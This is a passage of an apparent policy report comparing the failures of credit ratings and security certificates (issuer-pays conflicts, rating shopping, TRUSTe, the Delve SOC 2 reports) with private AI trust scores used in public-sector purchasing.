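Legal reliance on ratings weakened the main penalty for bad work, which is losing customers. An issuer needed an approved rating even if investors thought it worthless, because many institutions could not buy the bond without one. A rater could therefore make serious mistakes and keep most of its customers. *Ratings Reform* (2011) attributes the raters' poor performance before the 2008 crisis to their oligopoly, their near immunity from lawsuits and the practice of charging issuers for ratings.

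The rules also gave some investors a reason to welcome generous ratings. Two bonds might both be rated A, with one paying 5 per cent and the other 6 because investors consider it riskier. If an insurer must hold the same capital against both, the 6 per cent bond is more attractive, and the insurer does not want it downgraded. The issuer, the rater and the investor may then all prefer the inflated rating, while policyholders bear the risk.

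The issuer-pays model caused little visible trouble for about thirty years. In slides for Competition Policy International, White gives two reasons: the raters cared about their long-run reputations, and they had thousands of issuers as clients, so no single issuer had much power over them.

### Two tests using corporate bonds

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two firms' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

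S&P's average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 10 basis points, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because Moody's ratings of the same bonds would have risen too. The study is good evidence that payment raised ratings, but because it only compares the two raters, it doesn't establish whose earlier ratings were more accurate.

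Officials often hope that competition will keep raters honest. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* using the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare S&P's and Moody's ratings under strong and weak competition.

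Where Fitch had a larger market share, S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher and less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one analysis, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits a rater could expect from a good reputation, which gave it less reason to protect that reputation.

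Their result is disputed. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries (*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, 2015). Becker and Milbourn also mention research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered that market. A council should not assume that having more AI raters to choose from will make their scores either more or less accurate.

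### Pooled debt and the 2008 crisis

The worst failures came in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). In a CDO, a bank pools many debts and sells investors slices of the income. Losses fall on the lowest slice first, so the top slice can be much safer than the average debt in the pool. The rater decides how large the AAA slice may be, and a larger AAA slice makes the deal more profitable for the bank.

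*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses one leading rater's data on 916 CDOs to compare the AAA slices the rater's main model supported with those the rater approved. The 2009 draft reports that the rater added an average of 12.1 percentage points of the whole deal to the AAA slice, and that 84 per cent of its adjustments were upward. The weakest deals, the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA slices under the model, gained most. For these, the model supported an average AAA slice of 42.6 per cent and the rater approved 69.4 per cent.

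Neither the managers' experience nor protections such as insurance, which might have justified departing from the model, explained the adjustments, and the CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. The rater had also relaxed its own standard. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met its limit for AA but not for AAA. Griffin and Tang calculate that the adjustments and the relaxed standard together left the average AAA slice with the protection of a BBB one.

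The banks that built CDOs could run the raters' software before asking for a rating. If a bank disagreed with a rater about the assumptions, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another rater. Griffin and Tang's results don't prove that the rater inflated grades deliberately, and the SEC found only a few embarrassing messages in more than two million emails.

Their work suggests that someone could change an AI score after it is calculated, and the published formula wouldn't show this. The council should ask Marlow's rater for a record of every such change and the reason for it.

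Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crisis. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary report by its staff, described the raters' role, and the commission's final report followed in January 2011. The majority concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. It blamed faulty models, pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, thin staffing despite record profits, and weak public oversight. Former Moody's employees testified that the firm focused more on revenue after it became a listed company in 2000. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

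Because the damage had so many causes, we can't tell from the inquiry how much of it came from issuers paying for their own ratings. Better rating models might have prevented some of it, whoever paid.

### How rating shopping raises an honest score

Rating shopping can mislead a buyer even if every rater is honest. Say that the true score of Marlow's chatbot is 70 out of 100, and that each rater's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Marlow buys three independent ratings and publishes the best. The highest of three such errors averages about 0.85 standard deviations above zero, so the published score averages

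70 + 0.85 × 5 ≈ 74.

If the council sets a pass mark of 75, shopping also gives Marlow a much better chance of reaching it.

| Ratings bought | Average of the best score | Chance that the best reaches 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 72.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 74.2 | 40% |
| 5 | 75.8 | 58% |

The council should treat Marlow's 74 as about 70, to allow for the two ratings Marlow did not publish. A rival that bought one rating and published its score of 72 therefore probably has the better product.

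The gain from shopping for a rating shrinks as the raters' errors become more alike. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of three scores averages 73 instead of 74, and if the errors are identical, there is no gain. Becker and Milbourn cite a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which complex products lead to more shopping. AI systems are complex, and their raters use different tests, so the problem could be worse for AI scores than for ordinary bonds.

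Marlow can dispel the suspicion by showing the council every rating it bought, including any it abandoned after a preliminary result. The average of all three would be centred on the true score of 70, with a standard deviation of only about 2.9. But a rater that loses clients whenever it gives the lowest score may start adding a few points to every client's score, and then the average will also be too high.

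Ratings shopping is limited in the corporate bond market because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't hide a low rating by refusing to buy it. The banks that arranged CDOs could avoid a low rating this way, because no outsider could rate the deal without their data.

### The case for letting issuers pay

Ratings still contained useful information during the crisis. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, looked at the mortgage securities and CDOs that Moody's and S&P had rated in 2006. Those with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. He argues that nobody can forecast the depth of a recession, and that it is reasonable to ask raters only to rank investments correctly by risk.

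People who relied on AAA ratings needed more than a correct ranking of securities by risk. If 10 per cent of AAA securities, 30 per cent of AA and 50 per cent of A default, the ranking is correct, but anyone who took AAA to mean "almost no risk" will lose a lot of money. A correct ranking may be enough for a council choosing between two chatbots, but grades need a stable meaning when a council sets a pass mark or a law rewards a certificate.

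Mandel also points out that most bond buyers want ratings from several firms. Losses on mortgage securities below AAA were much higher when only one firm had rated them, and investors tend to demand higher yields when they suspect a rating is generous. Professional investors can protect themselves in these ways better than a council that buys one chatbot every few years.

A stronger argument is that issuers share confidential information with the raters they pay. Huang and Wang describe a study of 177 accounting frauds between 1999 and 2018 at companies rated by both S&P, which issuers pay, and Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's first warnings, such as downgrades, came on average 83 to 121 days earlier than Egan-Jones's.

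The study then added each firm's warnings to a model that predicted fraud from public information and had classified only 54 per cent of companies correctly. S&P's warnings raised the number of correct classifications by 2.5 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for Egan-Jones's. Even with S&P's warnings, the model was wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Still, if payment by issuers were all that mattered, one would expect S&P's warnings to have helped less than Egan-Jones's.

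S&P's analysts could read budgets and forecasts, visit sites and question executives in person. A rater that Marlow pays might likewise see incident logs that an outsider never would. But this access doesn't have to depend on Marlow paying. Marlow could open its logs to a rater that the council pays, and Huang and Wang suggest that regulators consider making companies share certain information with all raters.

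Investors who pay for ratings have their own biases. When a bond first goes on sale, they benefit from a cautious rating that lowers the price. Once they own it, they want the rater to be slow to downgrade it. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suits investors who want more income without holding more capital. Changing who pays would not remove the temptation created when laws rely on ratings.

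A council that paid for an AI rating might also be biased. It would want to know about faults before signing the contract, but two years later the official who chose Marlow might prefer not to hear of them.

### What reform changed and left alone

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 939A required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use other measures of creditworthiness. White supported this approach. He argued that regulators should rely less on the large raters and let smaller advisers compete with them, instead of adding more rules for raters.

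The act also made it easier to sue and penalise raters. Huang and Wang report that S&P's warnings of fraud became more useful after the crisis, while Egan-Jones's did not. They attribute S&P's improvement to the greater scrutiny. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but other things also changed in those years.

Congress also wanted the SEC to set up a system for assigning raters to new deals, so that a bank could not choose the most generous one, but the SEC never did. Mandel thinks such a system would give raters little reason to do good work, because they would get assignments anyway, and would leave officials to decide which raters belonged on the list. Bush thinks the SEC should adopt a refined version.

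The European Union kept issuer-pays but put more limits on it. Bush describes rules that restrict shareholdings, require some issuers to change raters periodically, and require two ratings for pooled debt. Bush considers these rules more effective than the American reforms, but bases this on legal analysis rather than a comparison of default rates. British law requires raters to review each rating at least once a year and check their methods against past results. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, still refers to the "inherent risk of conflicts of interest" in the raters' business model in its *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026).

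Much private reliance on the large raters also survived. Sibthorpe, in *Finishing What Congress Started*, reports that at the end of 2024 S&P had rated 94.3 per cent and Moody's 98.6 per cent of a group of 5,588 American investment-grade corporate bonds. Sibthorpe works for a competitor, Morningstar DBRS, but plausibly explains that investment funds' contracts and the indices they follow often name the large raters, and that section 939A didn't apply to private contracts. A council that writes one AI rater's name into its standard tender may find that name just as hard to remove.

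### Private ratings at insurance companies

Section 939A also left out insurance, which the states regulate. State rules still let ratings determine how much capital a life insurer must hold. In recent years insurers have bought many more loans and bonds with "private letter" ratings, which the rater shows to only a few parties. KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026) cites figures from Columbia Business School showing that these holdings rose from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5 to 12.2 per cent of insurers' bond portfolios.

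Institutional Investor reports International Monetary Fund figures showing that smaller, specialised firms rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from 2,000 four years earlier, while the three largest raters stayed at about 1,000.

Late in 2025 the chair of the bank UBS accused the insurance industry of "ratings arbitrage", as Segram (2026) recounts in *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities*. US senator Elizabeth Warren had already written to the large raters asking whether they were inflating ratings.

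In June 2026 three Columbia researchers, Li, Oh and Ricciardi, published evidence that private ratings are more inflated and less accurate than public ones, according to Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). The Royal Gazette reports that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, yet raters downgraded them less often.

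In a reply subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing", KBRA, a rating agency with an obvious interest in the matter, argues that the researchers overstate both the risk and its importance for insurers, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings agency disputes findings of private-credit risk study*. The researchers' own estimate partly supports KBRA on the second point. They calculate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private grades matched the assets' actual performance, which is less than 1 per cent of the $481 billion. The doubled loss rate is more worrying for what it suggests about ratings that few people can see than for its effect on insurers' capital.

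State regulators have begun to check the ratings themselves. *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that their national association, the NAIC, told Warren in September 2026 that it could now challenge private ratings when it thought this necessary. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports further checks on how insurers value such assets. To challenge an AI rating in the same way, a regulator would need access to the evidence behind it and staff able to judge that evidence.

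### How far the comparison goes

Credit ratings are a good guide to some problems with AI ratings and a poor guide to others.

| | Credit ratings | AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the issuer | Often the vendor |
| Hiding a low rating | Hard for public corporate bonds, easier for pooled debt | Easy, unless an outsider can test the same product |
| Number of clients | Thousands of bond issuers, far fewer banks for pooled debt | Many small vendors, but few leading developers |
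| Legal effect | Built into rules for decades, and still in state insurance rules | Mostly none so far |
| What the rater judges | A debt with written terms | Software that the vendor can change at any time |
| A second opinion | The market price, if the debt is traded | No equivalent |
| The failure to predict | Default | No agreed definition |

The first three rows are the closest match, and in the second and third an AI rating can resemble a CDO rating more than a corporate bond rating. Outsiders such as Gray Swan can test widely available models without the developer's consent, much as Moody's rates bonds that nobody has paid it to rate. But they can't test Marlow's chatbot with its private documents and filters unless Marlow gives them access. A rater that specialises in the leading developers has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt it far more than losing one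 railroad hurt Moody's.

AI ratings have an advantage in the fourth row because buyers can still ignore most of them, as investors could ignore John Moody's in 1909. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments license private regulators for AI, and treated the credit raters' record in 2008 as a warning of how such arrangements can fail. AI raters can also test a product directly, whereas a credit rater can't put a company through a recession to see whether it survives.

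The largest difference is in the last row. A default is a missed payment on a specific date, and creditors have good reason to notice it. Becker and Milbourn could therefore count defaults above and below investment grade, and Mandel could compare ratings from 2006 with outcomes over the next ten years. Still, Becker and Milbourn describe this feedback as slow and imprecise, because defaults are rare and may come long after the rating.

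If Marlow's chatbot wrongly tells a resident that she can't claim a benefit, she may never find out. If she does, she may complain to the council, which may not tell Marlow, and Marlow has no reason to tell its rater. An insurer that also certifies, as AIUC does, at least sees its own customers' claims, but most harmful answers never lead to a claim. Mandel defends issuer-pays on the grounds that raters fear for their reputations when a crisis reveals their mistakes. An AI rater has less to fear, because for most AI products nobody keeps a list of failures to compare with the rater's scores.

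## How security certificates have failed

Security certificates have been sold for longer than AI ratings, and outsiders have sometimes been able to compare the certificates with what certified companies did. Several of the failures they found had warning signs that a careful buyer could have noticed.

### The websites that wanted a privacy seal

From the late 1990s, a private rater called TRUSTe sold websites a seal certifying their privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct, endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

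A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether this was true of about half a million popular websites. The data on their behaviour came from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software automatically visited sites, entered a fresh email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

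Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal.

The companies with the most to hide have the most to gain from a badge, and they will apply for it if the checks are easy to pass. Economists call this adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. One company on its list, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

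The difference between TRUSTe's members and other sites shrank but remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. He made this comparison because the members might have looked worse only as a result of running complicated sites, where an automated test can detect more problems.

Responding to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe erred the other way. It also said that Direct Revenue had left the programme. The privacy objection has some merit, because a site could send its members hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But few visitors would have known that sites with the seal could do this. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

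TRUSTe's seal seems to have lost value gradually. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. These figures assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Edelman suggests that well-known, reputable companies gave the seal a good reputation, and that less reputable ones then joined to profit from it.

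TRUSTe's own website contained reasons to doubt its certificates. The terms forbade users to rely on them. The fact sheet listed two revocations in ten years, and TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any of them required a member to change anything. A council can ask an AI rater how many applicants it has refused, how many certificates it has withdrawn and how many complaints it has upheld.

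### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe also told the public that it checked its members every year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting itself as a nonprofit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to file detailed reports on some of its practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status.

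According to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company responded that it had missed less than 10 per cent of the reviews due, all for clients on multi-year contracts. Most of those contracts ran for two years, and TRUSTe had reviewed the clients every other year rather than every year.

TRUSTe missed 10 per cent of its reviews, and an unreviewed site displayed the same seal as one it had checked the week before, so visitors could not tell the two apart. A buyer has the same problem with an AIUC-1 certificate unless the vendor shows its latest quarterly retest.

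### Card readers and the choice of laboratory

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A vendor usually pays a licensed commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, and a government body then certifies the result. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that this arrangement is weak because a vendor will tend to choose the laboratory that asks fewer questions, charges less or finishes sooner. In the older American scheme, government staff did the evaluations themselves.

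*Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), by Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson, describes what looks like a result of this. The researchers examined two models of card reader widely used in British shops. Both had passed the payment industry's security approval. Most of their tamper sensors worked as designed, but none protected the line that carried data between the customer's card and the reader. The researchers tapped that line with a bent paper clip in one model and a needle in the other, and could record card details and PINs.

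The banks' trade association had described the readers as "evaluated" under Common Criteria, but they were not "certified", so no government body had reviewed the laboratory's work. Because the evaluation reports were secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the manufacturers had looked for a lenient laboratory. Anderson's account of the incentives is persuasive, but a competent laboratory could have missed the same fault.

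A shop or bank could have searched the public list of certified products for its card reader and asked why it was missing. AI vendors use similar wording when they describe products as "assessed against", "aligned with" or "tested to" a standard, all of which can be true of one that has no certificate.

### A pass in September and a breach in November

Companies that handle card payments have to meet the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, and the largest merchants need a formal assessment every year. The American retailer Target passed in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. In November attackers entered its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and they took the details of about 40 million payment cards. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, found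 that Target appeared to have missed several automatic warnings from its security software.

An assessor who confirms in September that a company has monitoring software and a procedure for handling its alerts can't check whether staff will follow that procedure in November. A retailer's assessment may also reveal little about its contractors' security. Before relying on Target's result, a bank could have asked which systems and outside connections the assessor examined, and what had changed since the assessment.

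Heartland, a payment processor, had also passed its assessment before criminals stole card data from its systems in 2008. A senior Visa executive said the following year that no breached company had yet been found to comply with the card industry's security standard at the time of the breach. Investigators who look closely after a breach will nearly always find some requirement the company had not met. If the industry then concludes that the company wasn't compliant, no breach can count against the standard or the assessor. A council should therefore also ask an AI rater to say in advance what kind of incident would show that the rating was wrong.

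### Delve's near-identical reports

A customer should learn more from a SOC 2 report than from a seal, because the report describes an independent accountant's tests of each security control and the results. Many companies now use software to gather the evidence, which can save everyone a lot of work.

In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned that some sellers of this software were steering clients to small networks of accounting firms that signed large numbers of reports. An auditor at Schellman said any five of these reports would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with such firms, so it had a commercial reason to complain, but within weeks outsiders could test the claim against a large set of leaked reports.

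The leak came from Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that raised $32 million in 2025 and promised to get customers through audits in days. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of "fake compliance". DeepDelver is the pseudonym of an employee of one of Delve's customers, who worked with people at several other customers. The table lists the three main allegations, the evidence for them, and the company's answers from its *Response to Misleading Claims*.

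| What DeepDelver alleges | What the documents show | What Delve answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. | Some drafts contained test results and a final verdict before the customer had described its systems. | Auditors supply the templates, run their own tests and issue the final reports. |
| Delve gave customers false evidence. | The platform offered ready-made board minutes, risk assessments and security incidents, which customers could accept as they stood. | These are starting points, and customers are responsible for editing them. |
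| Audit firms signed without checking. | Final reports for two customers had the same wording as the drafts, apart from the auditor's signature. | The auditors are independent and accredited, and customers may choose their own. |

DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. That alone proves little. If, as Delve says, its customers adopt a standard set of controls, their reports will share a lot of wording.

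Standard controls don't explain the matching test results. Of the 494 reports, 259 covered how controls worked over a period, typically three months. All 259 said the auditor could not test certain controls because the client had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers in that time. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report.

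Whether key staff have changed depends on the company. If each of 259 companies had an independent 95 per cent chance of no change in key staff during the period, the chance of no change at any of them would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million. The real odds are less clear because some of the files were duplicates or trial runs of the template, but anyone who had asked 200 growing start-ups about their staff would not have got the same answer from all of them.

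The files were mostly drafts, which an auditor could in principle have corrected before signing, so the comparison with final reports is important. DeepDelver shows that comparison for only two customers, Ziina and Cluely, though the post says the others match too. The documents also don't show how good the customers' security was. A company with a copied report may have excellent security that no auditor looked at. One customer, Duos Edge, had replaced the standard description of its systems with a detailed one of its own, but its report still contained the same tests and conclusions as everyone else's.

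About two weeks after the post appeared, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. In the same statement, Kaushik blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" by someone who had allegedly bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen data.

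If that is true, it is relevant to how DeepDelver's sources got the files, and perhaps to their motives, but it doesn't explain why the reports match. Kaushik's statement also describes the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own audit tracker, which makes it harder to dismiss the files as forgeries.

Most of the consequences so far have come from outside the courts. The Tech (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its programme, a move that Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described as "parting ways". DeepDelver says that two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled nearly all of Delve's recent clients. The blog Development Corporate reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve.

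No court appears to have ruled on the allegations. An April 2026 class action accuses Mercor, a company that suffered a data breach, of lacking basic protections. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* says Mercor relied on Delve, but Captain Compliance also sells compliance services. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates prove flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. If a council accepted a report on a test that was never run, it could have to answer to residents.

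The AICPA, which governs SOC 2, has changed how it supervises the audits, without naming Delve. In its peer review programme, accountants examine the work of other firms. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers should now treat audits as failing professional standards if the auditor did not design them around each client's risks and so produced identical reports, sample sizes and tests. Reading one file is often not enough to discover this, so where the risk looks high, reviewers will often compare about five audits led by different partners. From June 2026, the AICPA's staff also planned to contact review leaders before they began reviewing firms that do SOC 2 work.

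A council can use the same method. It probably holds SOC 2 reports from dozens of suppliers, and can compare Marlow's with another from the same auditor. The descriptions of the controls may well match, but if the results match too, including the reasons why some tests weren't possible, the council should ask the auditor for the evidence behind the results.

A buyer can also find out how many people work at the audit firm, how many reports they sign and what the firm's last peer review concluded. A low price and a fast turnaround are warning signs too. According to DeepDelver, Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sale and added a second certificate and 200 hours of security testing. The salesperson also said, as reassurance, that no Delve customer had ever failed an audit, but an audit that nobody fails doesn't help a buyer tell good suppliers from bad ones.

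### Certificates with better results

Edelman also tested BBBOnLine, a stricter privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles complaints about companies. Three of its 287 certified sites, about 1 per cent, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of other sites. Applicants had to join a local bureau, show a satisfactory record of handling complaints and go through a detailed review.

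The difference rests on only three bad sites and wasn't statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result also holds among complicated sites, but the paper's figures for that group point the other way, again without reaching significance. BBBOnLine therefore avoided TRUSTe's clear failure, but these results don't show that it worked.

The programme was also a commercial disappointment. The bureau's website reported only 631 certificates, applicants faced a backlog, and the bureau eventually stopped accepting new applicants. Its separate "reliability" seal had some 50,000 members, whom the bureau checked less closely and who were somewhat less trustworthy. When applicants pay for certification, they can favour an easy certificate over a demanding one, even if the demanding one is more informative, unless buyers insist on it.

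The best-known evidence that a security certificate can work comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who has access, and defence against malicious software. At the first level an assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire, and at the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the company's systems directly. Certificates last a year. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency behind the scheme, reports that organisations with these protections make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims.

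Part of that difference probably comes from who applies. A company that gets certified may already be more careful about passwords and backups, and would make fewer claims even without the certificate. TRUSTe's seal, by contrast, attracted worse companies. An insurer can use the difference whatever its cause, as it can with commercial security ratings. But the cause matters to a council that makes the certificate compulsory, because careless bidders will then get certified too, and the council can count only on the benefit of the protections themselves.

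There are still good reasons to expect security certificates to help. Many attacks exploit software that nobody has updated. An assessor can check whether a laptop has the latest update, and two competent assessors should agree on the answer. Insurers also have a reason to count how often protections fail, because they pay when that happens.

An AI certificate could be built the same way, but it would have to cover less than "trust". A certifier could check that Marlow's chatbot can't reach residents' case files without a login, that it logs every answer, and that Marlow has replaced last year's benefit rates. These checks wouldn't show that the chatbot gives good advice, but a second assessor could repeat them, and the council could see from its own records whether certified chatbots leaked fewer files or quoted fewer outdated rates.

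## Using a private score in government purchasing

A private score can influence a public purchase well before anyone compares bids, and even after both sides have signed the contract. In a typical purchase, the council works out what it needs, looks at what the market offers, writes a tender, chooses a bidder and manages the contract until it ends. Marlow's 810 could influence several of these steps.

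| Where the score enters | Example | What a mistaken score can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller's catalogue or sales pitch | An official notices the 810 while looking for products | Put weak products on the shortlist |
| Bidder questionnaire | Bidders list any ratings they hold | Little, if staff check it against other evidence |
| Entry condition | The council rejects any chatbot below 800 | Exclude a sound product |
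| Award criterion | The score earns points towards the total | Pick the wrong winner in a close contest |
| Monitoring duty | Marlow must keep its score above 750 | Penalise a product that hasn't changed, or miss one that has got worse |

Catalogues and sales pitches deserve more attention than they usually get. *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, distinguishes agency-directed AI purchases from vendor-driven ones. When a vendor initiates contact, it also chooses which rating the official sees first.

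### The Tumeryk and Carahsoft agreement

On 20 August 2026 Tumeryk and the reseller Carahsoft announced that Carahsoft would distribute Tumeryk's AI Trust Score platform to the public sector, directly and through other resellers. Public bodies can order it through three existing contracts, known as contract vehicles, which save them much of the work of arranging a new one. NASA runs one, SEWP V, for federal agencies. The other two, TIPS and OMNIA Partners, mainly serve state and local bodies.

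Under the agreement, an agency would buy the scoring software and use it to assess its own AI systems for security, privacy, compliance and other properties. Carahsoft says the tool can do this without sending prompts to outside services. In *Tumeryk & Carahsoft bring AI trust score to agencies*, Salivio (2026) considers this likely to matter to agencies with confidential material. Because the agency pays for the score, the chatbot's vendor can't threaten to take its business to a more generous rater.

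A place on a contract vehicle establishes how an agency can order the product and from whom, but it isn't an endorsement. Nothing in the announcement suggests that NASA or anyone else behind the three vehicles tested whether the scores are accurate. Salivio explains that such vehicles can shorten a purchase and help young technology firms that have no large public-sector sales team. These are good commercial reasons to be on one, but they aren't evidence that a score is valid.

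ExecutiveBiz's *Carahsoft to Distribute Tumeryk's AI Trust Score Technology to Public Sector* reports that Carahsoft also took on 2Trust.AI's monitoring and compliance tools in April and Cohere's AI models in July. An agency can therefore buy an AI model and a tool for checking it from the same reseller. Carahsoft also sells Truyo's "AI scorecards", public reports on how well an organisation governs its AI, which a government agency can use to show residents its commitment to responsible AI. Tumeryk can also sell to government buyers through Amazon's cloud marketplace, where AWS's *Tumeryk AI Trust Score(TM) Manager [GovCloud]* describes a version that scores prompts in real time.

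According to the August announcement, Tumeryk and Carahsoft were "pursuing" federal contracts. No resulting award appears to have become public by early December 2026. An agency could still have bought the tool, since a small order is easy to miss when spending records show only the reseller's name. But a bidder or salesperson who says that government "uses" the AI Trust Score should be able to name an agency that does.

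The August announcement names only SEWP V. CGP, a trade group for government contractors, reports that NASA made more than 2,000 awards under the next version of the contract, SEWP VI, and that ordering is due to begin on 1 November 2026. A federal buyer should therefore ask Carahsoft which contract now covers the product.

### Two federal memoranda

Carahsoft's announcement cites recent guidance from the White House and several agencies as evidence that government needs measurable ways to manage AI risk. The main federal purchasing rules call for measurement but don't mention private trust scores. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies spend and manage. Its director set out the general rules, known as M-25-22, in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). They apply to contracts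 from tenders issued since about the end of September 2025, but not to national security systems or to common commercial software, such as a word processor, that happens to include some AI.

M-25-22 relies mainly on the agency's own tests. During market research, agencies should seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. When they compare proposals, they must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let the agency keep testing, for example every quarter, with data that is similar to what the product handles in actual use and that the vendor can't see.

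An agency may let the vendor run these later tests instead, but it must then oversee them closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. A score of 810 alone would fall well short of that. The contract also may not bar the agency from telling others in government how the vendor tests its product or what the results were.

Stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions about matters such as access to housing, credit or public services. A chatbot that decides benefit claims would almost certainly meet that definition, but one that only explains the rules might not. The vendor of a high-impact system must give the agency enough information to complete an impact assessment.

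The second memorandum, M-26-04, covers large language models and depends much more on vendors' documents. It implements President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request at least four things from every vendor:

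- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the product, often with benchmark scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad answers

An agency that wants more information can ask for the vendor's own bias tests, the methods behind them, and its benchmark scores. It can also ask a company such as Marlow, which doesn't develop the model it sells, what filters and instructions it has added. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where they can.

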